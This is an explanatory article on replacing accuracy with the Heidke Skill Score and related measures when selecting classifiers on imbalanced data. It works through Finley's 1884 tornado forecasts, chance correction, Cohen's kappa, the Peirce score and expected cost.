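# Replacing accuracy when classes are imbalanced: how the Heidke Skill Score and its rivals change which classifier is selected

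## Two-by-two tables, base rates and how a model is selected

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, by convention called positive and negative. It might decide whether an email is spam, or whether a magnetically active region on the sun will produce a large flare in the next day. People who build classifiers usually train dozens, with different settings or algorithms, and keep the one that scores best on data it wasn't trained on. Most often that score is accuracy, the share of cases the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy can be a poor guide when one class is rare, and weather forecasters have been proposing replacements since the 1880s. One of these is the Heidke Skill Score, which corrects accuracy for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Outside meteorology, it is usually called Cohen's kappa.

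In *All-Clear Flare Prediction Using Interval-based Time Series Classifiers*, Ji, Aydin and colleagues (2021) tuned a classifier to forecast solar flares. They replaced accuracy with "forecast skill scores, mainly Heidke Skill Score", and described the change in one sentence. Whether such a replacement changes which classifier is selected depends on a few quantities, all calculated from a table of four counts.

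### The four counts

In the early 1880s Sergeant John Finley issued forecasts twice a day of whether tornadoes would form in 18 regions of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, sets out the results like this:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | a = 28 (hits) | b = 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
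| Finley forecast none | c = 23 (misses) | d = 2,680 (correct rejections) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | n = 2,803 |

In machine learning this table goes by the name of confusion matrix, and its cells are the true positives (a), false positives (b), false negatives (c) and true negatives (d). Some authors put the forecasts in the columns instead of the rows, so it pays to check the labels before copying a formula. Six rates follow from the counts:

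- The base rate, s = (a+c)/n, is the share of cases that are truly positive: 51/2,803, or 0.018.
- The predicted-positive rate, r = (a+b)/n, is the share that the forecaster or model labels positive: 100/2,803, or 0.036.
- The hit rate, H = a/(a+c), is the share of true positives that it catches: 28/51, or 0.549.
- The false-alarm rate, F = b/(b+d), is the share of true negatives that it wrongly labels positive: 72/2,752, or 0.026.
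- Precision, a/(a+b), is the share of positive labels that are right: 28/100, or 0.28.
- Accuracy, (a+d)/n, is 2,708/2,803, or 0.966.

In the same set of forecasts, Finley was right 97% of the time, predicted just over half of the tornadoes, and was wrong in nearly three out of four of his tornado forecasts. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) regard such disagreement between measures as the expected result of applying different formulas to imbalanced data.

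The false-alarm rate is easily confused with the false-alarm *ratio*, b/(a+b), which is one minus precision. For Finley's forecasts the rate is 0.026 and the ratio is 0.72. Stephenson warns against mixing them up. Ji and colleagues define "FAR" as the ratio, but for one model, a decision tree, they list a FAR of 0.109 and a precision of 0.10, so the ratio must be about 0.90. The 0.109 fits the false-alarm rate implied by their other results for that model.

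H and F each use a single column of the table. Precision uses both columns, which ties it to the base rate:

precision = sH / (sH + (1−s)F)

The denominator here is r, the predicted-positive rate. If tornadoes had struck in half of all cases and Finley had kept the same H and F, his precision would have been 0.95 instead of 0.28, even though he would have been no better at telling days with tornadoes from days without them.

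A dataset's base rate also depends partly on how the dataset was assembled. The flare data that Ji and colleagues used have roughly 50 negatives for every positive, a base rate of about 2%. They also had a thinned version, with many of the negatives discarded, that has about 6.4 negatives per positive, a base rate of around 13.5%. They tuned on the thinned version and tested on the full one.

### The decision threshold and the ROC plane

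Finley gave yes-or-no forecasts. Most classifiers instead output a number between 0 and 1, which users read as the probability that the case is positive. Someone then has to choose the decision threshold above which a case counts as positive. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, call the threshold "a decision parameter, not a model parameter", since users can change it without changing the model.

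An invented example shows the effect of moving the threshold. Of ten days, three have an event and seven do not. The model's probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on the days with an event. On the days without one, they are 0.7, 0.4 and five values below 0.2.

| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 7 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 7 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
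| 0.25 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 7 | 1 | 0.29 |

Lowering the threshold can only add positive labels, so neither H nor F can fall. Lowering it to gain hits risks adding false alarms, and how far to lower it depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

Each row of that table is a point in the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) plane, a square with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical. A model traces its ROC curve as its threshold moves. Perfect labels sit in the top-left corner, where F = 0 and H = 1. Labelling everything negative gives the bottom-left corner, and labelling everything positive gives the top-right. Random labels fall on average on the diagonal between those two corners, because they mark the same share of positives and negatives as positive. Finley's forecasts are a single point close to the left edge, a little above halfway up.

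The plane is more than a convenient picture. Two candidates that face the same test set share the same n and the same s, and with those fixed, H and F are enough to rebuild the whole table:

a = nsH, b = n(1−s)F, c = ns(1−H), d = n(1−s)(1−F)

Any score computed from the four counts is therefore a function of a candidate's position in the ROC plane, once the base rate is known. Accuracy, for example, is sH + (1−s)(1−F). At Finley's base rate, the weights are 0.018 on H and 0.982 on 1−F, so a change of one percentage point in F moves accuracy as much as a change of 54 points in H. Other scores trade off H and F differently, and comparing scores comes down to comparing these trade-offs.

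### One grid search, step by step

Training sets most of the numbers in a model. The rest, called hyperparameters, are chosen beforehand. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, give the example of a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees. Its hyperparameters include how many trees to grow and how many of the available variables each split may consider. Boosting, which grows trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it, also has a learning rate that shrinks each new tree's contribution.

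People can't read good values directly off the training data, so they try several and compare the results. The simplest method is a grid search, which tries every combination on a list. The documentation for *GridSearchCV* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, has a toy example that uses a support vector machine. This classifier places the boundary between the classes to leave the widest possible gap. The candidates differ in the kernel, the function that determines what shapes the boundary can take, and in one setting of that kernel.

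| Candidate | Score on fold 1 | Score on fold 2 | Mean | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial kernel, degree 2 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 2 |
| Polynomial kernel, degree 3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 4 |
| Radial kernel, gamma 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Radial kernel, gamma 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.855 | 1 |

The procedure first sets aside a test set. It then splits the remaining data into equal parts called folds, two in this example and five by default. For each candidate, it trains a model on all the folds but one, has that model label the fold left out, and computes the score from those labels and the true ones. It repeats this until every fold has been left out once, then averages the scores. This is called cross-validation, and it ensures that no model is scored on cases it trained on. With four candidates and two folds, it trains eight models. The procedure then selects the candidate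 with the highest mean score, retrains it on all the folds together, and estimates its performance on the test set.

The scoring function is used only after a model has labelled a held-out fold and before the scores are averaged across folds. Replacing accuracy with the Heidke score therefore leaves all eight fitted models unchanged, but it can change their scores and so which one is selected. If no scoring function is specified, scikit-learn uses the model's default, which for classifiers is usually accuracy.

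The choice of folds also matters. In the flare data, each case covers twelve hours of measurements and starts an hour after the previous one, so neighbouring cases share eleven hours. Random folds would put near-copies of the same case on both sides of the split, and a model could do well by memorising them. Ji and colleagues split the data by period instead.

### Only the order matters

The winning mean in the example is 0.855, but the search would have selected the same model had it been 0.82 or 0.99. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification*, describe a score as only a way to rank methods by the numbers it assigns them. Two scores with quite different values can therefore be equivalent for selection. For example, picking the highest accuracy and picking the lowest error rate always lead to the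 same model. A new score can also be better motivated than accuracy in every respect and still not change the result of a given search, if it ranks the same candidate first.

Averaging over folds can change which of two scores' rankings agree. F1, which combines precision and hit rate, is 2a/(2a+b+c), and the Jaccard index is a/(a+b+c). Each rises whenever the other does, so they rank models in the same order on any single table. But if one candidate has F1 values of 0.9 and 0.3 on two folds and another has 0.62 on both, the second wins on mean F1, by 0.62 to 0.60, while the first wins on mean Jaccard index, by 0.50 to 0.45. Averaging is certain to preserve the agreement only when one score is a linear function of the other, as with accuracy and the error rate.

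Some search methods use the size of the scores, as well as their order, during the search. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) mentions Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far to decide which settings to try next. The size of the scores can then affect which candidates are tried, although the highest-scoring candidate is still selected at the end.

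### Three things people call a score

A *training loss* is the quantity that an algorithm minimises when fitting a model. Bandeira and colleagues point out that minimising the number of errors directly is in general computationally infeasible, even for a straight-line boundary. The error count changes in jumps, so a small change to the model usually leaves it the same and doesn't show which direction would reduce it. Algorithms therefore minimise a smoother substitute. Logistic regression uses the logistic loss, which shrinks gradually as the predicted probability of the correct class rises. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, which is zero for cases on the correct side of the boundary by at least a set margin and, for the rest, grows in proportion to how far they fall short of that margin.

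A *score for yes/no labels* is calculated from the four counts after a threshold is applied. Accuracy, precision, F1 and the Heidke score are examples. At a threshold of 0.5, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "positive", so the difference between them doesn't affect the score.

A *proper scoring rule* evaluates the probabilities themselves, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. One example is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. If an event has a true probability of 0.2, a forecast of 0.2 has an expected score of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a flat "no" (a forecast of 0) and 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* distinguishes *predicting*, for which it recommends proper scoring rules in both training and evaluation, from *decision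 making*, where scores from the four counts apply.

The categories overlap a little. Log loss, also called logistic loss, is both a training loss and a proper scoring rule. Some measures fit none of the three categories. The area under the ROC curve, for example, depends only on how a model ranks the cases from least to most likely, and *LxCIM* (2025) puts measures of this type in a separate category. The Heidke score and its closest rivals all use yes/no labels, so they are calculated after the threshold has been applied.

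### The same quantities under other names

Meteorologists, doctors, psychologists and computer scientists developed and named many of these measures separately. The equivalences below draw on Piérard and colleagues and on *Appendix C Verification Measures* in the manual for MET, a software package that checks weather forecasts. The Peirce Skill Score, which dates from 1884, is the Heidke score's main rival.

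| Quantity | Other names in forecasting | Names in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | Probability of detection | Recall, sensitivity, true positive rate |
| False-alarm rate (F) | Probability of false detection | False positive rate, one minus specificity |
| Precision | One minus the false-alarm ratio | Positive predictive value |
| Base rate (s) | Sample climatology | Prevalence, class prior |
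| Heidke Skill Score (HSS) | – | Cohen's kappa |
| Peirce Skill Score (PSS) | True Skill Statistic, Hanssen–Kuipers discriminant | Youden's J, informedness |

Balanced accuracy, common in machine learning, is a linear rescaling of the Peirce score, so a search that uses either one selects the same model. Single-letter symbols are less reliable than names. In one output format described in the MET documentation, H is the hit rate as usual, but F is the predicted-positive rate (the share of cases with a positive forecast), not the false-alarm rate.

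## Accuracy when one class is rare

Finley reported his forecasts in the *American Meteorological Journal* in July 1884, giving the percentage that were correct for each district and month. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) notes that Finley did not comment on these very high figures. On 15 August, a reader who signed as "G." replied in *Science* that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still be right 95% of the time.

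The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert made the same point in September. (Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that Gilbert was G., but knows of nothing that confirms it.) Someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right on 2,752 of the 2,803 occasions (98.2%), while Finley was right on 2,708 (96.6%). This result is now called the accuracy paradox. Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reprints Gilbert's diagnosis that Finley had lumped together successes with a rare event and successes with a common one, without weighting them, as if both were equally hard to get.

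Within six months of Finley's article, Gilbert, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the mathematician Myrick Doolittle had all proposed replacements for accuracy. Murphy gives their formulas and Finley's results:

| Proposal | Formula | Finley | Never forecasting a tornado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert, September 1884 | a/(a+b+c) | 0.228 | 0 |
| Gilbert, September 1884 | The same, with the hits expected by chance subtracted from top and bottom | 0.216 | 0 |
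| Peirce, November 1884 | H − F | 0.523 | 0 |
| Doolittle, December 1884 | (H − F) × (a/(a+b) − c/(c+d)) | 0.142 | Undefined |

In 1888 Doolittle also corrected accuracy for chance. This gave him what is now called the Heidke Skill Score, almost 40 years before Heidke, but he saw no scientific value in it. He thought averaging the success of two such different kinds of forecast was worthless with or without a correction.

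### Hits must outnumber false alarms

Finley and the constant forecaster disagree only on the 100 occasions when Finley forecast a tornado. He was right on 28 of them, and the constant forecaster would have been right on the other 72. In symbols, the difference between their accuracies is

(a + d)/n − (b + d)/n = (a − b)/n

A model beats "always negative" on accuracy only if its hits outnumber its false alarms, which means its precision is above one half. Its misses don't matter for this comparison, because "always negative" misses those cases too.

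Finley's precision was 0.28 overall, but it varied a good deal. Murphy reprints the counts for each set of forecasts, from which the last column follows:

| Forecasts | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Finley's accuracy | Accuracy of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8 hours | 6 | 37 | 7 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| April, 8 hours | 11 | 14 | 3 | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| May, 8 hours | 8 | 2 | 6 | 98.6% | 97.5% |
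| May, 16 hours | 3 | 19 | 7 | 95.2% | 98.1% |

Gilbert wrote that the constant forecast did better than Finley in every period Finley had published. That is true of each month as a whole, but not of the eight-hour forecasts for May, where eight of Finley's ten tornado forecasts came true. In April, Finley correctly forecast 11 of 14 tornadoes, but the constant forecast still had three more correct forecasts out of 934.

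Had Finley correctly forecast all 51 tornadoes with the same 72 false alarms, his accuracy would have been 97.4%, still below the 98.2% he would have scored by never forecasting one. Some of the false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported, since Finley warned that his 800 or so observing stations were too few for the territory. If 22 of them were, he would have had 50 hits and 50 false alarms, and his accuracy would have equaled that of never forecasting a tornado.

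Finley could have raised his accuracy by withdrawing tornado forecasts at random. Stephenson calculates that if Finley had withdrawn 49% of them, so that he forecast as many tornadoes as occurred, his hits would have fallen from 28 to 14 and his false alarms from 72 to 37, but his accuracy would have risen from 96.6% to 97.4%. A tornado forecast withdrawn at random has a 72% chance of removing an error and a 28% chance of creating one, so on average accuracy keeps rising until there are no tornado forecasts left.

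### How the rare class loses its weight

The formula for accuracy, sH + (1−s)(1−F), shows the same thing, because the hit rate H can contribute at most s, the base rate. Catching every positive instead of none raises accuracy by 50 percentage points if the classes are balanced, by 1.8 points at Finley's base rate, and by 0.1 points if the event happens once in a thousand cases. As s shrinks, accuracy approaches 1−F. A model that never predicts the event has an F of zero, the lowest possible value.

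To beat it, a model needs sH to be larger than (1−s)F, which is the precision condition written in terms of rates. The next table varies only the base rate for an invented model that catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 5% of negatives.

| Base rate | Model's precision | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of "always negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 92.0% | 80% |
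| 10% | 0.64 | 93.5% | 90% |
| 5% | 0.46 | 94.3% | 95% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 94.7% | 98% |

The model's accuracy rises as the event becomes rarer, but the constant model's accuracy rises faster and overtakes it when the base rate falls to about 5.9%.

Finley's contemporaries also disagreed about which cases to count. In *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887), the meteorologist Hazen objected to Gilbert's first formula, which gives no credit for correct rejections. He argued that the only relevant days were the 50 or so each year on which tornadoes were very likely somewhere. Predicting which districts will escape on such a day takes knowledge, and Hazen thought a correct "no tornado" forecast next to a threatened district deserved nearly as much credit as a missed tornado there deserved blame. Restricting the test to those days would also raise the base rate, so always forecasting "no tornado"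 would lose some of its advantage. Correct rejections therefore can have value, although a great many of those in Finley's total were easy.

### The case against accuracy

Accuracy is still in wide use. A review of papers from three machine-learning conferences in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2026) found that they relied mainly on accuracy and the area under the ROC curve. The argument for abandoning it when one class is rare goes roughly like this:

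- A score for selecting models should rank a model with skill above one that gives every case the same label.
- Accuracy can rank them the other way round.
- Accuracy is therefore unfit for selecting models.

If Finley had skill, his table is enough to show that accuracy can reverse the order. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, take skill to mean doing better than chance, and Finley clearly did. If 100 tornado forecasts were scattered at random over the 2,803 occasions, the expected number of hits would be 100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8. Finley had 28, more than 15 times as many.

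It is harder to show that skill should always take priority over accuracy. G. thought it obvious that an expert's work should be measured by its excess over "the man who knows nothing of the subject", but the result depends on how that excess is measured. If it is measured by the number of correct forecasts, Finley's excess was minus 44.

Suppose a clerk has to correct every wrong label by hand, and each correction takes a minute whichever way the label was wrong. Finley's 95 errors would take 95 minutes to correct, and the constant forecaster's 51 errors would take 51 minutes. The clerk is right to prefer the constant forecasts, even though only Finley knows something about tornadoes.

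Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, states this defence in general form. Ferrer assigns a cost to each kind of error and averages the costs over all cases in the test set to get the expected cost. If both errors cost 1 and correct labels cost 0, the expected cost is (b+c)/n, which is one minus accuracy. Ferrer then divides this by the expected cost of the best constant decision, so a value above 1 means users would be "better off throwing away the system" and always making that decision. With equal costs, Finley's value is 95/51, or 1.86.

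This seems right, so the argument above doesn't hold in general. Whether a forecaster has skill is a separate question from whether anyone should act on the forecasts. Stephenson also distinguishes skill from value, and points out that neither guarantees the other. Gilbert wanted to know whether tornado forecasting was making progress, and accuracy is a poor measure of that whatever the consequences of the errors. Someone choosing which of two sets of labels to act on needs to know how much harm the errors will do.

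The defence is limited if the model outputs probabilities. The constant forecast beats the model at its current threshold, but raising the threshold may leave a smaller set of positive labels that are mostly right. Ferrer therefore treats a value above 1 as a sign of a problem in the decision step, not as evidence that the model has learned nothing.

### The price of a miss

A tornado forecaster's errors, unlike the clerk's, are probably not all equally serious. Let a miss count k times as much as a false alarm. Finley's weighted errors then total 72 + 23k, and the constant forecaster's total 51k. Finley's forecasts are better if 28k is more than 72, that is, if a missed tornado is more than about 2.6 times as serious as a false alarm. This threshold is 1.3 for his April forecasts and 6.2 for his March forecasts. In general, a model beats "always negative" when k is greater than b/a, the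 ratio of false alarms to hits. When k is 1, this reduces to the condition that hits must outnumber false alarms.

Ebert and Milne object that accuracy often rewards forecasts without skill and encourages "no" forecasts of severe events, where a miss is usually much worse than a false alarm. The second objection matters more for choosing whose forecasts to act on, and it isn't new. Peirce's reply of 1884 included a formula for the average profit per forecast, and Murphy describes Nichols's argument in 1890 that a probability too low to justify an ordinary weather forecast might still justify a tornado warning. False alarms also do harm, which can grow as people stop believing the warnings, as Stephenson illustrates with the boy who cried wolf. So k is limited, but it would be surprising if it were as low as 1 for tornadoes.

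Treating all errors as equally bad, as accuracy does, can also determine how a model is tuned. Ebert and Milne discuss a 2004 study by Heierli and colleagues of a method that looks up the past days most similar to today and forecasts an avalanche if at least a chosen number of them had one. Accuracy rose as that number was raised, levelling off at 90% or more from four days upwards in Swiss data and at about 80% from five days upwards in Scottish data. But raising the number can only remove avalanche forecasts, so it can't add any hits. The whole gain came from avoiding false alarms, and the method missed more avalanches as its accuracy improved. Ebert and Milne call this a seriously bad trade, though someone who only wanted fewer errors would accept it, and the two views differ only on how much worse a missed avalanche is than a false alarm.

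Weighting misses and false alarms equally can also produce ties. Ebert and Milne give two forecasts with an accuracy of 98.8%, one with a single miss and five false alarms, the other with five misses and a single false alarm. Their two tables contain different numbers of events, so they couldn't come from the same test set, but the same tie can occur within one. In a test set of 500 days with ten events, one model might catch nine events and raise five false alarms, while another catches five and raises one. Each makes six errors, so their accuracy is the same, although most people who had to prepare for the events would strongly prefer one model over the other.

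The problem with accuracy is that it weights a miss and a false alarm equally, and people can use it without noticing this. The consequences are easier to see when one class is rare, because there are few misses and even a modest number of false alarms outweighs them, but rarity doesn't make the equal weighting wrong. If the two errors are about equally harmful, accuracy is the right score at any base rate, and a constant model that scores best on it should be selected. Otherwise, *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* (Ferrer, 2025) recommends using the expected cost, with weights that reflect how harmful each error actually is. Other replacements for accuracy also imply relative weights for the two errors.

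Even when both kinds of error are equally bad, the test data has to have the same base rate as the data the model will be used on. On the thinned solar-flare data that Ji and colleagues used for tuning, the hypothetical model with H = 0.8 and F = 0.05 would be 93% accurate, compared with 86.5% for the constant model. On the full data, where flares are much rarer, the constant model would be more accurate.

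## The Heidke Skill Score: accuracy corrected for chance

A skill score measures how far a forecaster has got from some reference forecast towards a perfect one. Its general form is

skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

A forecast that matches the reference gets a skill score of 0, and a perfect forecast gets 1. EUMeTrain's *Heidke Skill Score (HSS)*, a training page for meteorologists, lists persistence (a forecast that the weather won't change) and climatology (a forecast based on what is usual) as possible references. The Heidke score is calculated from accuracy, which is 1 for a perfect forecast, and its reference is the accuracy that random forecasts would achieve.

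### The accuracy expected by chance

"Random" here means shuffling Finley's 100 tornado forecasts and 2,703 forecasts of no tornado and assigning them blindly to the 2,803 occasions. On average, the share of the 100 tornado forecasts that came true would equal the base rate, which gives (a+b)(a+c)/n hits. The same reasoning gives the other three cells.

| | Expected from random forecasts | Finley | Difference |
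|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | (a+b)(a+c)/n = 1.8 | 28 | +26.2 |
| False alarms | (a+b)(b+d)/n = 98.2 | 72 | −26.2 |
| Misses | (a+c)(c+d)/n = 49.2 | 23 | −26.2 |
| Correct rejections | (b+d)(c+d)/n = 2,653.8 | 2,680 | +26.2 |

Ebert and Milne show that the four differences have the same size, (ad−bc)/n. The shuffle keeps the row and column totals fixed, so each extra hit means one fewer false alarm, one fewer miss and one more correct rejection.

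Random forecasts would therefore be right on about 2,655.6 occasions, an accuracy of 0.947. In terms of rates, this is rs + (1−r)(1−s): the chance that forecast and outcome are both positive plus the chance that both are negative, if the two have nothing to do with each other. Finley's accuracy was 0.966, so

HSS = (0.966 − 0.947) / (1 − 0.947) ≈ 0.36

To write the score in terms of the four counts, multiply top and bottom by n. The top becomes the number of correct forecasts beyond those expected by chance, 2(ad−bc)/n. The bottom becomes the number of errors expected by chance, which is the sum of the two middle rows of the table. The remaining n cancels:

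HSS = 2(ad−bc) / [(a+c)(c+d) + (a+b)(b+d)]

For Finley's forecasts, the numerator is 2 × (28 × 2,680 − 72 × 23) = 146,768 and the denominator is 51 × 2,703 + 100 × 2,752 = 413,053, so the Heidke Skill Score is 0.355.

HSS is perhaps easiest to understand as one minus the ratio of actual errors to errors expected by chance. Finley made 95 errors, 36% fewer than the 147.4 expected from random forecasts. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research body, calls this a "36% improvement in forecast accuracy" over random chance. That wording is easy to misread, because accuracy itself was less than two percentage points higher than chance.

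### From Doolittle to Cohen

Doolittle derived this formula in 1888 by extending Gilbert's estimate of lucky hits to lucky correct rejections. According to Murphy, Doolittle calculated a score of 0.355 for Finley's forecasts and found that the formula passed every test Gilbert had set for his own formula. He still dismissed it because it combined two such different kinds of success. By an earlier measure of his, skill accounted for 92% of Finley's success with tornado forecasts but only 15% of his success with forecasts of no tornado.

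The table of differences is a partial answer to him. Correct rejections made up 99% of Finley's correct forecasts, but only half of his correct forecasts beyond chance, which consisted of 26.2 hits and 26.2 correct rejections. Correcting for chance changes the mixture a great deal, although the score still combines the two kinds of success in a single number.

Doolittle's formula can also be written in terms of the one he was extending, as HSS = 2G/(1+G), where G is Gilbert's ratio with the chance hits subtracted. Finley's score of 0.216 on Gilbert's formula becomes 0.355 on Doolittle's. Because HSS rises whenever G does, the two scores rank models identically on any one test set.

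Later meteorologists overlooked the 1888 paper. Murphy, a forecast verification specialist, admits not knowing its formula before researching the history. The score is instead named after P. Heidke, who proposed a version for any number of categories in 1926. In *Erfolg und Güte örtlicher Vorhersagen im täglichen Wetterdienst*, Heidke (1928) then wrote at length about the success and quality of local forecasts for the Deutsche Seewarte, the German marine observatory in Hamburg.

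The psychologist Jacob Cohen published kappa in 1960 for a different purpose. Suppose two doctors sort the same scans into "healthy" and "ill", and nobody knows the right answers. If both say "healthy" nearly every time, they will agree on most scans even if neither looks at them. Cohen's formula allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of scans on which the doctors agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave out the same number of "healthy" and "ill" labels at random. If a model replaces one doctor and the true labels replace the other, p_o becomes accuracy, p_e becomes rs + (1−r)(1−s), and kappa becomes the Heidke score.

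The formula works unchanged with more than two classes. p_e is still the sum, over all classes, of the share of cases that the model puts in a class times the share that truly belong to it. Murphy reprints a table of 154 forecasts from the Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts in early 1889, sorted by the meteorologist H. H. Clayton into six kinds of weather. The forecasts were right 106 times, or 68.8%. Chance would give 46.9%, so the score is 0.41. The score treats every error the same, whether the forecaster predicted rain and got light rain or predicted fair weather and got snow. Clayton wanted a measure that accounted for the size of an error, and in 1968 Cohen published a weighted kappa that can do so.

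### Zeros, limits and symmetries

Most of the score's properties for two classes are easier to see after rewriting it in terms of rates:

HSS = 2s(1−s)(H−F) / (r + s − 2rs)

A constant forecast scores 0, because H and F are either both 0 or both 1. Never forecasting a tornado therefore has a lower Heidke Skill Score than Finley's forecasts, even though it was more accurate. Only a forecast with no errors scores 1.

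When a model labels as many cases positive as there really are (r = s), the denominator of the Heidke score becomes 2s(1−s). This cancels the same factor in the numerator and leaves H − F, the Peirce score. For example, Stephenson's version of Finley's forecasts, with 49% of the tornado forecasts withdrawn at random, has 14 hits, 37 false alarms and 37 misses, and its Heidke and Peirce scores are both 0.261. Finley's original forecasts, with almost twice as many tornado forecasts as tornadoes, have a Heidke score of 0.355 and a Peirce score of 0.523.

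Both Murphy and EUMeTrain give the range of the Heidke score as minus infinity to 1. Some skill scores do have no lower limit, because a forecaster can make any number of times more errors than a very good reference. But with two classes the Heidke score can't fall below −1. Adding 1 to it gives

1 + HSS = [4ad + (b−c)² + (a+d)(b+c)] / [(a+c)(c+d) + (a+b)(b+d)]

and nothing on the right can be negative. The score reaches −1 only if every label is wrong and the classes are equally common. When one class is rare, even a disastrous forecaster stays close to zero. Someone who got all 2,803 of Finley's cases wrong would score −0.04, because a random forecaster with that many tornado forecasts would have been right only 3.6% of the time. A small negative score is therefore no sign that a model is nearly as good as chance.

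Swapping the numbers of false alarms and misses leaves the score unchanged. With 23 false alarms and 72 misses, Finley would still have scored 0.355, while his Peirce score would have dropped from 0.523 to 0.271. This symmetry makes sense for Cohen's doctors, since it shouldn't matter which of them comes first. It is less informative about models, because the swap changes how many cases are actually positive (from 51 to 100 in Finley's table). Two models tested on the same data can therefore have swapped counts only if each has as many false alarms as misses. So the symmetry doesn't mean that a miss and a false alarm lower a model's score by the same amount.

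The score is undefined (zero divided by zero) when every case belongs to one class and the model labels them all correctly. This can happen in a small test set that contains no events. If the model wrongly flags a single case in such a set, the score becomes 0.

### Why the reference depends on the model

A skill score can select a different model from accuracy only if its reference differs between candidates. If the reference is the same for all of them, subtracting it from accuracy and dividing by one minus the reference is a linear rescaling, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The next table compares Finley's forecasts, which contained 95 errors, with Stephenson's thinned version, which contained 74.

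| Reference | Errors expected from the reference | Skill of Finley's forecasts | Skill after random withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never forecasting a tornado | 51 | −0.86 | −0.45 |
| Random forecasts, with as many tornado forecasts as tornadoes | 100.1 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Random forecasts, with as many tornado forecasts as the forecaster made (Heidke) | 147.4 for Finley, 100.1 after withdrawals | 0.36 | 0.26 |

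Only Heidke's reference puts the original forecasts ahead. Withdrawing tornado forecasts by coin toss uses no knowledge of tornadoes and discards some, so a measure of skill ought to fall. Accuracy rises, but the random forecaster in Heidke's reference also makes fewer tornado forecasts and gains even more accuracy, so the Heidke score falls. Random withdrawals lower the score of any model that does better than chance. They shrink H − F and r in the same proportion but leave the base rate s unchanged, so the denominator can't shrink as fast as the numerator.

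A side effect of this protection is that, when positives are rare, a model that labels more cases positive has an easier reference to beat. For example, of the two models that tied on accuracy over 500 days, the one with nine hits and five false alarms has a Heidke score of 0.74, and the one with five hits and one false alarm has 0.62. Many people would agree with that order, but it comes from how the score defines chance, not from a judgment about how much an extra hit is worth compared with an extra false alarm.

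Other definitions are possible. Ebert and Milne point out that a perfect forecaster would have made 51 tornado forecasts, not 100, and would have had about 100.1 correct forecasts beyond chance. Finley had 52.4, and dividing that by 100.1 gives 0.523, the Peirce score. Heidke's version divides the same 52.4 by 147.4, a figure calculated by assuming perfect accuracy but keeping Finley's 100 tornado forecasts.

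Clayton also objected in 1889 that Gilbert had calculated chance from the frequency of tornadoes in the months being forecast, when he should have used the record of earlier years. Murphy agrees that using the same months underestimates skill, because it gives no credit for recognising that a season will be unusual. Clayton's change matters for judging how good a forecaster is, but it would be odd to make it when selecting a model. A random forecaster who always used the historical frequency would be the same reference for every candidate, so the candidates would be ranked as they are by accuracy.

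### Whether chance matters when the truth is known

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, reject kappa's correction for chance when choosing AI judges, which are usually language models that label other models' answers, for example as safe or as violating a policy. They argue that kappa measures how consistently two annotators label the same items, whereas someone choosing a judge wants to know how well it matches the truth, and "correcting for chance is irrelevant when the ground truth is known."

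When two doctors agree by luck, they may both be wrong, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. But a label that matches a known truth is right however the model arrived at it. A clerk who corrects wrong labels by hand is saved as much work by a lucky label as by a skilful one. Choosing Finley's forecasts for their higher Heidke score would give that clerk 44 more corrections to make than always forecasting no tornado.

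However, this argument, if applied consistently, leads back to plain accuracy. Collot and colleagues also reject accuracy, because a judge can do well on it by always choosing the majority class. They are objecting to success that takes no skill, and that objection applies even though the truth is known. They recommend Youden's J, which is another name for the Peirce score, and note that random guessing gets 0 on it. This is because J subtracts F from H, and F is the hit rate that random labels would have at the same false-alarm rate. So they also correct for chance, but differently from Cohen.

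Finley's table shows which of his forecasts came true, but not how many were right by luck. He got 2,708 right, while random forecasts would be expected to get about 2,656 right. Any measure of whether he could tell dangerous days from safe ones has to allow for these chance successes.

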